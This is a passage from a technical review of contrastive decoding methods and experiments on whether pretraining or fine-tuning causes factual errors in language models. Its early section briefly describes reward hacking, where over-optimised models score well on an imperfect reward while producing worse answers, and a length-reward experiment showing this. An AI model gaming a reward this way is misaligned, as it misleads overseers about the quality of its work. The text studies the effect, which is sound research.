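which is the optimum for a penalty of beta / (1 + alpha). With alpha = 1, the contrast imitates training with half the penalty, and with alpha = 9, a tenth of it. Values between −1 and 0 interpolate between the two models, while positive values extrapolate beyond the fine-tuned one. (Their method, DeRa, has a parameter lambda equal to 1 + alpha, which is not the mixing weight.)

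Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer a probability of 20% and a wrong one 80%, and the reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one. Training with beta = 1 raises the correct answer to 40%, and training with beta = 0.5 would raise it to 65%. Applying the contrast with alpha = 1 to the beta = 1 model also gives 65%, without a second training run.

Under this derivation, the fine-tuned model is a geometric mixture of the reference model and the model that any weaker penalty would have produced. The equation is rather trivial because it holds for every lambda below 1, so no value identifies an ideal model. The contrast reduces the penalty's effect, which means it removes a safeguard rather than a contaminant. Developers include the penalty because rewards are imperfect, and a model optimized too strongly for one produces answers that score well but read badly, which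 researchers call reward hacking.

The derivation also requires the subtracted model to be the penalty's reference model, which is usually a supervised fine-tuned model, one that developers have already trained on example answers. Liu and colleagues say that a pretrained model may serve instead, but if the penalty's reference was the supervised model, subtracting the pretrained one also amplifies everything the supervised stage changed, an effect that no setting of beta can reproduce. Working token by token also only approximates the result, as it does for a geometric mixture of whole texts.

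### What happened when DeRa loosened the penalty

The simplest experiment used a reward based only on length, which was 0 for a summary between 40 and 50 units long and −1 for any other. Liu and colleagues trained separate models with different penalties and found that DeRa's imitations of them earned similar rewards and produced similar spreads of lengths. As the length reward rose, however, the judge model PaLM 2 rated the summaries worse against those of the reference.

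Liu and colleagues then tested DeRa on summarising Reddit posts, using a reward learned from human preferences and values of alpha as high as 9. The judge preferred some of the looser settings to the original one, and results from retrained models confirmed this. They also measured how often a model gives the human-preferred summary a higher average log-probability than the rejected one. On this measure, the gap between DeRa and retraining widened as alpha grew. They attribute the gap to extrapolation, where the approximation breaks down.

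Extrapolation up to alpha = 1 gave little improvement with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, because the original model already scored close to the best result on a conversation benchmark. Liu and colleagues also retrained Zephyr with twice the penalty. The table below gives its scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

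| Zephyr model | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference, before preference training | 43.6 | 36.5 |
| Retrained, beta = 0.2 | 54.7 | 30.0 |
| Original, beta = 0.1 | 57.5 | 12.7 |

Halving the penalty from 0.2 to 0.1 raised the TruthfulQA score by 3 points and lowered the mathematics score by 17. If the contrast imitates a weaker penalty, applying it to the original Zephyr might further improve TruthfulQA and further hurt mathematics, though these figures come from trained models and not from decoding.

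In the hallucination test, a PaLM 2 model had to rewrite a list of arguments for and against a proposal as prose, adding nothing. Liu and colleagues first trained a reward model to detect additions, using 723 examples labelled by people, then trained the PaLM 2 model on 60 prompts. With nearly all the weight on the reference model, a passage about student debt included an invented point about low-income borrowers. At alpha = 1 the passage kept to the supplied arguments, but at alpha = 4 the model copied them word for word and inserted stray characters.

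The pattern of fewer faithfulness errors followed by a loss of fluency is plausible, but Liu and colleagues present it as a qualitative example and give no hallucination rates. They also omit the answer at alpha = 0, so the example doesn't show whether extrapolation improved on the fine-tuned model or whether ordinary fine-tuning had already removed the invented content. The reward here targeted hallucination directly, unlike most preference training.

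In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) later ran DeRa at alpha = 1 on four pairs of models, each time subtracting the supervised model from a preference-trained one. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers and a correction removes the advantage of longer ones.

| Model | Win rate at alpha = 0 | Win rate at alpha = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
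| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 11.4% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 25.2% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 20.2% | 28.6% |

The larger models improved and the smaller ones got worse. This split may be less clear than it seems, because the 3-billion-parameter model improved from 11.6% to 19.8% on another benchmark, Arena-Hard. The paper also reports AlpacaEval results for the two small models under DeRa that are identical to two decimal places, which may be a copying error. None of these benchmarks measures factual accuracy separately.

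Zhu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student to reproduce the contrasted predictions of a reasoning model and its further-trained version. On competition mathematics, the further-trained version scored 37.5%. The student scored 41.3% with alpha = 0.5, 37.5% with alpha = 1, and 29.6% with alpha = 9, slightly below the reference model's 30.0%. For image generators, *DeRaDiff* (2026) reports that interpolation between the two models was the most stable setting and gave the best results. These findings suggest that modest extrapolation can help if the original penalty was too strong, but may bring no gain otherwise.

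### A straight line through model sizes

The theorem of Chang and colleagues, that contrasting a large model with a small one extrapolates to a much larger one, follows in one line. If each token's logit is a + b × s, where s is the logarithm of the number of parameters and every token has its own a and b, the contrast gives

(1 + alpha)(a + b × s_large) − alpha (a + b × s_small) = a + b × [s_large + alpha (s_large − s_small)]

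The right-hand side is the logit of a model that lies further along the same line. Each unit of alpha adds one more step of the original length. (In terms of the temperature T by which they divide the small model's logits, alpha is 1 / (T − 1).)

The line also helps to explain why earlier experiments worked better with a very small subtracted model. Two points that lie far apart support a longer extrapolation, and a tiny model is less likely to know the easy answers. Easy answers are where the method goes wrong, because the large model has little room to improve on them. Some invented logits for the question about bees show the effect at alpha = 0.5:

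| Token | Small model | Large model | Contrasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bees | 8 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Invertebrates | 0 | 7 | 10.5 |

The large model gives "Bees" about seven times the probability of "Invertebrates", but the contrast ranks "Invertebrates" higher. The usual plausibility cut-off of one tenth doesn't prevent this, because "Invertebrates" has more than a tenth of the top token's probability. Chang and colleagues call this failure "obvious blindness". They also plotted it for the words "President of the United States Joe Biden", which even small models can complete. With T = 1, the limit of very large alpha, the contrast gave the right next word a probability close to zero at every position.

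Their alternative, asymptotic probability decoding, fits a curve to a token's probabilities across a family of models:

p(s) = p_limit + a exp(−b (s − d))

As s grows, the curve flattens and approaches the probability p_limit. For a token whose probability rises with size, the method first replaces p with 1 − p, so the same curve shape works for both rising and falling probabilities. The probability of "Bees" can then level off near a high value, while that of "Invertebrates" levels off near a lower one.

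Running every model in the family at each token would be too slow, so they fine-tune the small model so that subtracting it from the large one produces the estimated limits directly. Generation then takes no more computation than ordinary contrastive decoding. During training, a small neural network fits a curve from the estimated limit through the observed probabilities, and a poor fit pushes the small model toward a different limit. Other terms in the loss discourage overestimates and keep the small model near its original predictions. They trained on one million lines of Wikipedia.

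Chang and colleagues measured factual errors by having models continue sentences from Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of names in the continuations that the relevant articles don't mention, of sentences that the articles support, of word pairs that are distinct (a measure of variety), and of continuations with severe repetition.

| Model and decoding | Names not in articles | Supported sentences | Distinct word pairs | Severe repetition |
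| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 6.9B, no contrast | 43.3 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 1.3 |
| Pythia 6.9B, contrastive | 40.9 | 6.0 | 39.6 | 1.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B, asymptotic | 40.0 | 6.6 | 38.8 | 2.7 |
| OPT 6.7B, no contrast | 34.3 | 10.7 | 31.3 | 2.9 |
| OPT 6.7B, contrastive | 36.0 | 11.7 | 36.1 | 2.5 |
| OPT 6.7B, asymptotic | 32.3 | 13.4 | 37.0 | 5.2 |

The asymptotic method produced fewer unsupported names than ordinary contrast at similar variety, but about twice as much severe repetition. Plain decoding produced less varied text here, which gave it fewer chances to name something wrong. Two people rated the factuality of 150 continuations from 1 to 5, and the asymptotic method averaged 2.07 against 2.00 for ordinary contrast. This difference is weak evidence because the correlation between the two raters was only 0.39. Combining each method with an adaptive rule for discarding unlikely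 tokens widened the difference to 2.31 against 2.16.

On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Pythia's accuracy rose from 65.8% to 67.1% with the contrast and 68.5% with the asymptotic method. OPT's rose from 66.4% to 70.7% with the contrast and 69.5% with the asymptotic method. These tests kept only questions whose correct answer the large model already ranked in its top 20 tokens. OPT's 13-billion-parameter model performed worse than its 6.7-billion-parameter one on this and several other question sets, so a hypothetical larger OPT model is not reliably a better target.

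### Models of equal size

A fine-tuned model and its parent are the same size, so s_large − s_small in the formula above is zero, and the hypothetical model stays that size however large alpha is. The theorem's premise is that size alone determines the logits, which means the two models must have identical logits. Any change fine-tuning makes to the logits contradicts this premise, so the theorem does not justify subtracting the parent's logits.

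The same algebra works if another quantity replaces model size. Chang and colleagues suggest the amount of preference data or of hallucinated training data, but they are not certain that their curves would fit models after instruction or preference training. The number of training steps is a more direct choice. If the starting model is the reference, alpha = 1 then corresponds to training for twice as many steps, provided that the logits change linearly with the number of steps.

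Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, tested this for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They fixed a set of written solutions and recorded the log-probability of every token in them at successive checkpoints. The median R², the share of variation that a straight line explains, was between 0.73 and 0.84 in the twelve reinforcement-learning runs they tabulate. It was 0.34 in a supervised run on school mathematics, but that run used a far higher learning rate and a different dataset, so the comparison doesn't isolate the type of training. They argue that a noisy reward lets only frequent, consistent patterns accumulate. As they predicted from this explanation, adding random noise to supervised training made the paths of the weights straighter.

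Wang and colleagues extrapolated the logits from two checkpoints, which raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 41.9% with standard training to 44.6%, and on a programming test from 17.9% to 19.8%. They didn't measure hallucination. The tokens that changed most, and most steadily, were connecting words such as "wait" and "but", while tokens in arithmetic steps hardly changed. An extrapolation that mainly changes how a model organises its reasoning may improve its answers to mathematics problems without supplying missing facts.

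They also extrapolated the weights. With checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, accuracy rose as they extrapolated further, peaked at around step 900, and then fell as small errors in the estimated direction outweighed the benefit. The case for straight-line extrapolation is thus strongest for reinforcement learning, with the model from just before it as the reference. A pretrained parent is usually an earlier model, with supervised training in between.

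### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, write each model's logits as those of an unknown optimal model plus an error. Let e_s be the error of the stronger model and e_w that of the weaker one. The contrast gives

optimal logits + (1 + alpha) e_s − alpha e_w

The optimal logits survive with a weight of exactly one, so everything depends on the errors. Suppose both have a mean of zero, with standard deviations ε for the stronger model and kε for the weaker one, where k is greater than 1. If rho is the correlation between them, the variance of the contrasted error is

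ε² × [(1 + alpha)² + alpha² k² − 2 alpha (1 + alpha) rho k]

With perfect correlation the bracket is a perfect square, and the standard deviation falls to ε × |1 − alpha (k − 1)|. (Tao and colleagues call their version of this expression a variance, but it is a standard deviation.) With independent errors the last term vanishes, and the variance can only grow. For a weaker model with errors twice as large, the contrasted error has these standard deviations, as multiples of ε:

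| Correlation | alpha = 0.2 | alpha = 0.5 | alpha = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.32 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 1.26 | 1.80 | 2.83 |

Even with a correlation of 0.75, only a weak contrast helps. The formula implies that a positive alpha can reduce the error only if rho is greater than 1/k. If the subtracted model is just as accurate as the favoured one, k is 1 and no correlation is high enough. This applies, at least for factual errors, when a pretrained model is as factually accurate as the model fine-tuned from it.

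The geometric mixture is a special case of this calculation. If log p_ft is a weighted average of log p* and log p_ref, the fine-tuned model's error is lambda times the parent's, apart from a constant. The correlation is then 1, k is 1/lambda, and the errors cancel completely at alpha = lambda / (1 − lambda), the value the mixture derivation gives. Tao and colleagues' account therefore relaxes the mixture assumption by allowing the fine-tuned model some errors of its own.

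An experiment on image generators tests the cancellation directly, because the experiment's optimum is known. In *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) made two damaged copies of a good model, one lightly damaged and one heavily damaged. They applied the contrast formula to the two copies and measured how far the resulting images differed statistically from real ones, using a score called FID (lower is better).

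| Damage to both copies | Undamaged | Lightly damaged | Heavily damaged | Contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly disabled units | 2.56 | 4.98 | 15.00 | 2.55 |
| Noise added to the input | 2.56 | 3.96 | 9.73 | 2.56 |

When both copies had the same kind of damage, the contrast recovered the original quality almost exactly, with alpha at 1.25 and 1. When one copy had disabled units and the other had input noise, no positive alpha helped, even though the heavily damaged copy was much worse than the other. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) restates the condition that the weaker model's faults must be compatible with the stronger model's.

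Karras and colleagues also ran the contrast on undamaged models, and one of these tests resembles contrasting a fine-tuned model with its parent. Subtracting a model of the same size that had trained for less time improved the score from 2.56 to 1.51, so the two models don't need to differ in size. But both had trained on the same images for the same task, and Karras and colleagues warn that changing the training data between stages, as fine-tuning does, could violate their assumptions.

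### Which models EpiCoDe contrasts

Tao and colleagues designed their method for tasks with little training data. They train an instruction-tuned model for two passes over the data, saving a checkpoint after the first. They then extrapolate the weights slightly beyond the final model, in the direction from the checkpoint to the final model. In the main form of their method, decoding favours this extrapolated model and subtracts the ordinary fine-tuned one, whereas other methods subtract the pretrained parent.

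The experiments tested four models on Chinese legal questions, school mathematics and logical reasoning, and repeated each training run ten times. The table gives average accuracy over the three tasks. "Contrast only" subtracts the one-pass checkpoint from the two-pass model.

| Starting model | Fine-tuned | Extrapolated weights only | Contrast only | EpiCoDe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.8% | 50.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% |
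| Qwen2 1.5B | 52.2% | 53.1% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 64.3% | 65.0% | 65.3% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 55.8% | 57.7% | 58.5% |

EpiCoDe beat the fine-tuned model in 117 of 120 comparisons, though the gains were small for three of the models. In the legal task, most of the improvement came on questions that needed the longest reasoning. The benchmarks score final answers, so they don't measure whether the explanations contained fewer invented statements.

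Changing the subtracted model gives some indirect evidence about shared errors. When Tao and colleagues subtracted the initial instruction-tuned model instead, accuracy often fell below that of plain fine-tuning, especially in mathematics, although Qwen2 7B still gained slightly. Subtracting the one-pass checkpoint usually gave higher accuracy than subtracting the initial model, but lower accuracy than subtracting the final fine-tuned model. They conclude that similar errors matter more than a large gap in ability. Subtracting a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model from the extrapolated 7-billion-parameter one lowered average mathematics accuracy by 7.7 points, and in two runs accuracy fell from about 57% to 16%.

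These results fit the theory, but Tao and colleagues infer the correlation from accuracy rather than measuring it. The extrapolated and fine-tuned models are also so close that k can be only slightly above 1, which leaves little error to cancel and requires a correlation close to 1. This is consistent with the modest gains, but it also means the results provide little evidence about a distant parent, for which k may be larger and the correlation lower.

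### Observations that would separate the accounts

The penalty account and the mixture account predict different results when the reward is unrelated to truth. In the mixture account, errors come from the pretrained model and the contrast removes its contribution, so errors should become rarer whatever the training rewarded. In the penalty account, the contrast only loosens a penalty, so the reward should rise, but accuracy should improve only where the reward depends on it. The length experiment by Liu and colleagues favours the penalty account, since reward rose while the summaries got worse. Counting factual errors in the same experiment would be a more direct test.

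One could distinguish extrapolation from a mixture by continuing the training. Under a geometric mixture with a fixed p*, every checkpoint's log-probabilities lie on a line from the parent to p*, and training should slow down and settle at p*. If the log-probabilities instead changed linearly with training steps, the predictions would keep moving at a steady rate even after accuracy had peaked. Uneven speed along the line lowers R² without contradicting the mixture, so the low R² for supervised training in Wang and colleagues' experiment doesn't refute it. It would be better to check whether different tokens' log-probabilities change in fixed proportion to one another across checkpoints.

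Tokens where the parent prefers the correct answer and the fine-tuned model prefers a wrong one are a useful test of error cancellation. The contrast strengthens the preference for the wrong answer in every such case. Both forms of mixture average p* with p_ref, so if p* and p_ref both rank the correct token above the wrong one, the fine-tuned model must too. Each reversal therefore means that either the mixture assumption is false for that prediction or the "ideal" model is itself wrong there. Partly independent errors allow such reversals, as long as shared errors are common enough to outweigh them.

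## Training experiments on whether pretraining or fine-tuning supplies the errors

The contrast can turn a correct answer into an error even when both models prefer the correct one. Suppose the pretrained model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.02, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.6 and 0.3. Greedy decoding from the fine-tuned model would still choose the correct token. With alpha = 1, the contrast multiplies each fine-tuned probability by its ratio to the parent's:

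correct: 0.6 × (0.6 / 0.9) = 0.4

wrong: 0.3 × (0.3 / 0.02) = 4.5

So the contrast selects the wrong token, and does so for any alpha above about 0.22. The usual cut-off doesn't remove this token because it has half the top token's probability. Subtracting probabilities instead of log-probabilities doesn't help either. With lambda = 1/2, the implied ideal model gives the correct token a probability of 0.30 and the wrong one 0.58.

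The effect is easier to see as odds, the probability of the correct token divided by that of the wrong one. At alpha = 1, the contrasted odds are the fine-tuned odds squared, divided by the parent's odds. The last row below is the example above, and all the figures are invented.

| What fine-tuning did | Parent's odds | Fine-tuned odds | Contrasted odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partly corrected an error | 0.25 | 0.80 | 2.56 |
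| Left an error as it was | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Strengthened an error | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Partly overwrote a correct answer | 45 | 2 | 0.09 |

Subtraction helps only with errors that come from pretraining and that fine-tuning has partly corrected. Researchers can find out how common such errors are by controlling what a model learns at each stage.

### Facts lost during fine-tuning

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested whether fine-tuning overwrites correct answers. They asked each pretrained model simple factual questions in 20 runs, with different worked examples in the prompt, and kept the facts that it consistently got right ("known") or never got right ("unknown"). They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on known facts left out of the training data. The figures are for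 Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Part of the network trained | Training facts | Unknown facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | Known and unknown | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All | Known only | – | 95.8% |
| Attention layers only | Known and unknown | 1.0% | 93.1% |

(Attention layers move information between tokens. The other main layers, called feed-forward layers, process each token separately, and training only those gave almost the same result as training everything.)

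In the first one or two passes over the data, the model learned the question format, and accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and accuracy on the held-out ones fell by about 15 points. Accuracy did not fall when the training data contained no unknown facts, so the drop came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself. The experiment repeats the design of a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, which also found that new facts increase hallucination. Both studies count only errors on questions that the pretrained model could answer, so they can show that fine-tuning causes errors but not what share of all errors it causes.

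To find the mechanism, Kaplan and colleagues taught models invented places and the countries they belong to. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the name-like places but by no more than 4 with the identifiers, although the models had learned the new facts perfectly in both cases. If the cause were limited storage, or a general habit of answering whether or not the model knows, both kinds of name should have done similar damage. The researchers also tested names with one or two pieces replaced by random characters. At 10,000 facts, the loss was 2.1 points for pure identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for the partly random names, and 10.3 for fully name-like places. The loss was larger for names whose internal representations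 were more similar to those of real cities.

Their explanation treats the network as a memory that pairs a representation of each subject with an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the logit of "Greece" for Bergadena. It also raises the logit of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to how much the two representations overlap. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy once the accumulated increase in a wrong answer's logit exceeds the lead "Italy" had over that answer.

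On this account, the contrast would multiply the push on such facts by 1 + alpha, just as it multiplies the reward in the penalty derivation. At alpha = 1 the push doubles, so the model would get wrong every fact whose margin is less than twice the push, including many that it still answers correctly after fine-tuning. In the opening example, the parent's margin is log 45, or 3.8, and the push is 3.1, so the fine-tuned model still answers correctly. The contrast would raise the push to 6.2, which exceeds the margin and makes the answer wrong.

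Kaplan and colleagues' remedy works in the opposite direction. They save a copy of the model after one pass over known facts, then penalise the model during further training when its predictions move away from the copy's. This cut the drop on held-out facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Penalties on changes to the weights reduced the drop much less. The successful penalty was a KL penalty, roughly the kind that the contrast loosens, but the saved copy had already learned the question format, so it was not the pretrained model itself.

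Ordinary instruction data did less damage. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, accuracy on held-out facts was 79.5%, compared with 82.0% for the pretrained model. The highest accuracy any of the training methods reached during training was 86.9%, so some fine-tuning improved factual answers before further training made them worse. Contrasting the fine-tuned model's predictions with the pretrained model's would amplify both the early gain and the later loss.

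Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, had more control over what the model knew because they invented the people as well as the facts. They continued pretraining on some of the invented biographies to make those facts known, then fine-tuned on questions about four attributes, such as university and year of birth. When every training example for one attribute was about a person who did not appear in pretraining, accuracy on that attribute for known people fell by more than half. Accuracy also fell on unrelated real-world questions. Even a few unknown examples severely reduced accuracy if the training set contained no known examples of the same attribute. Mixing in known examples delayed the decline.

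They also measured how much attention the model gave to the person's name as it began to produce the answer. This attention fell as the share of unknown facts rose, which suggests that the model relied more on the wording of the question and less on the person. Training on a small number of known facts at the end restored much of the attention and reduced the errors. Contrasting the fine-tuned and pretrained predictions would presumably exaggerate the tendency to answer from the wording, but they did not test this.

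### Answering questions the pretrained model could not

Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds when it never knew the answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argued that a model which can't work out the answers to some of its fine-tuning examples learns a blind guess that fits them on average, and falls back on that guess when later questions are unfamiliar. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions where the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. The model favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions, but its predictions approached an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar.

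They then fine-tuned three versions on TriviaQA. The first was trained on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned to questions at random, and it gave that answer equally often whether or not a test question was familiar.

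Rewards had a similar effect. With 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, a random guess among four options averages −1.75 points. Models learned to guess when abstaining also scored −3, and to abstain when it scored 0.

Kaplan and colleagues' result with random identifiers is evidence against blind guessing as the explanation for forgotten facts, but the two findings are compatible because they concern different questions. For an unfamiliar question, the pretrained model has no correct answer to contribute. The contrast should then strengthen whichever response fine-tuning taught, which reduces hallucination only if that response was to abstain.

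Longer answers give a model more chances to state things it didn't learn in training. In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 write biographies of 183 people, and used an automatic checker to measure the share of facts that were correct. The share was 53.1% for the pretrained model, which had five example biographies in its prompt, and 44.7% after fine-tuning on human-written answers.

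This drop is weaker evidence of lost knowledge than it appears, because the fine-tuned model stated more correct facts per biography than the pretrained model (21.1 against 15.3). It also stated more wrong facts (26.8 against 13.5). It had learned to write more, and most of what it added was false. The example biographies may also have helped the pretrained model.

A smaller experiment by Lin and colleagues isolates the effect of the training answers' content. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on biographies from two sources: the pretrained model itself, and the same model with access to retrieved documents. The retrieval-based biographies were more accurate (55.4% against 39.1%), but training on them produced a less accurate model (35.7% against 37.9%). Accuracy fell to 23.5% with preference training that used the retrieval-based biographies as the preferred examples and the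 model's own as the rejected ones. Like the decoding-time contrast, this preference training pushes the model away from what the pretrained model would have written, and here it pushed the model towards text containing facts that it didn't have.

If unfamiliar claims in the training answers cause errors, removing those claims should help. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split each training answer into single claims, wrote five questions about each factual claim, and sampled two answers to each question from the pretrained model. They kept a claim if the pretrained model could recall it on at least two questions and contradicted it on no more than two. For Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters, 79.4% of the factual claims passed. Another model then rewrote the answers without the claims that failed, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little was left.

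On 500 biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 36.0% with the original answers to 56.2% with the rewritten ones. But refusals rose from 4 to 252, and the total number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. Answered biographies averaged about ten supported claims in both cases, while their average number of unsupported claims fell from about 18 to 8. This improvement must come partly from skipping little-known people, since almost all the refusals were for people the ordinary model had hallucinated about. The paper's headline score rose more, from 34.1 to 76.4, because it counts a refusal as fully supported.

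Becker and colleagues also varied only the share of known claims, with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals in every training set.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals (of 500) | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

This is good evidence that unfamiliar claims in the training data matter, but mostly because they change when the model refuses. It fits the TriviaQA experiment, in which a model said "I don't know" more often to unfamiliar questions than to familiar ones only if that answer had marked unfamiliar questions in training. A training set that was half unfamiliar was about as bad as one that was entirely so. (The answers with no known claims were also somewhat shorter, which the design did not control.)

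Becker and colleagues did not reproduce the benefit that Lin and colleagues found from training on a pretrained model's own answers. In their replication, 34.0% of claims were supported, slightly less than with ordinary fine-tuning. A pretrained model's own text also contains false claims, and training on that text may reinforce them. Fine-tuning can add errors, but that does not mean the pretrained model is a reliable source.

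### Errors already present in the pretrained model

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) attributes some errors to associations learned in pretraining, even when the model has the relevant facts. In one example, a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because they have learned to associate short distances with walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash.

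In their larger test, Hu and colleagues described a scientist in terms that fit two similar candidates, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Across 2,925 questions, eight configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek had error rates from 2.5% to 37.2%. They also asked each model about the deciding facts in two separate questions. Depending on the configuration, 36% to 80% of the errors occurred where the model had answered both of these correctly. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.4%.

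These results show that a model can fail to use a fact it has, but they don't show that pretraining is responsible. Hu and colleagues derive a formula in which the model chooses the more frequent association, but they assume that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two candidates, and that assumption already contains most of the conclusion. A simple version of the idea failed, since all eight configurations made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Hu and colleagues suggest that specific links, such as one between a person and an award, matter more than fame. They could not inspect the training data, and every model had already been fine-tuned, so they had no pretrained versions to compare them with.

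*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) searched pretraining text for the false statements that 14 models produced. When models wrote code that imported nonexistent software packages, 38% to 72% of the invented names appeared in the text searched. Some were private modules from someone's project, which a model had treated as public packages. For questions about where US senators studied, the correct university was usually in the text, so those errors were failures of recall. Only one of the models in the package search had public training data, so the search used similar collections for the others. A name's presence in the training text also doesn't prove that the model copied it.

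Older work on news summarisation offers a cleaner comparison, because researchers could train the same kind of model with and without pretraining. In *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared PEGASUS, which was pretrained, with a model that was not. Both had learned to summarise from the same older articles. The researchers gave them articles from 2020 to 2022 that contradicted facts in their older training text, and people labelled the unsupported content in the summaries.

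| BBC articles, 2020–2022 | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries with outdated facts | 39.8% | 33.3% |
| Summaries with unverifiable or ungrammatical content | 24.1% | 67.6% |

Pretraining made outdated facts somewhat more common, as expected if remembered facts override the article. But the model without pretraining also produced them in a third of its summaries, and it can only have learned them from the fine-tuning data. Cheang and colleagues also trace one error to that data, "Prime Minister David Cameron" in a summary about Boris Johnson's government. On CNN articles, the rates of outdated facts were 3.9% with pretraining and 4.7% without. The BBC training summaries often name people who aren't named in the articles, which teaches a model to supply names from memory, while the CNN summaries stay close to the text.

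Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had earlier found a benefit from pretraining on BBC articles from the same period as the training data. 26.9% of a pretrained model's summaries contained nothing unsupported, compared with 20.7% for a model of the same design trained from random weights. Including summaries whose unsupported content was true raised the figures to 34.7% and 25.3%. Only 23.1% of the journalist-written summaries used as fine-tuning targets were faithful. These models learned much of their unfaithfulness during fine-tuning, by correctly imitating unfaithful examples.

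These comparisons remove pretraining altogether, a far larger change than subtracting a pretrained model's predictions. They do suggest that pretraining makes summaries more faithful overall, and that the outdated facts it introduces are the exception worth targeting.

### When a document contradicts memory

Whether subtraction can target them depends on whether fine-tuning makes a model rely more on the document or on its memory. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) found that instruction tuning made models follow the supplied text less closely when it was a short false claim. They put statements such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball" in the prompt and counted how often pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions gave the false answer. In another condition, they expanded each claim into a short, coherent passage.

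| Model | Short claim, pretrained | Short claim, tuned | Passage, pretrained | Passage, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Fine-tuning made all three models rely more on memory. Contrasting their predictions with those of the pretrained versions should therefore push them further in that direction, which would reduce factual errors when the supplied claim is false but increase faithfulness errors. The risk is greatest when the claim correctly updates something the model learned. Pandere and colleagues tested only false claims, so the size of that risk is unknown. With coherent passages, the fine-tuned and pretrained models differed little, so the contrast would have less to amplify.

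Whether fine-tuning makes a model rely more or less on text the user supplies may depend on the training data. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that few examples in three common instruction datasets depend on such text, and argues that models learn from these datasets to give it less weight. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes earlier work by Goyal and colleagues in which training a model on answers it had already learned increased its reliance on memory, while training it on documents that contradicted its memory reduced that reliance.

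Fine-tuning can therefore make a model more faithful to the document, but it may also change other behaviour. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), training the chat model Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a supplied text made it more faithful but lowered its instruction-following score by 37.9%. Contrasting the model's predictions before and after this training would probably increase faithfulness and make instruction following even worse.

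There may also be few errors left for the method to correct. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single supplied source in 94% to 100% of cases. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 unsupported statements in summaries from the more capable models in their study. Of these, 83% misrepresented something in the document, for example by attaching an action to the wrong person, and only 17% introduced an outside fact. Subtracting remembered facts can't be expected to fix a misreading unless fine-tuning has also improved the model's reading comprehension.

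### Errors that subtraction can be expected to reduce

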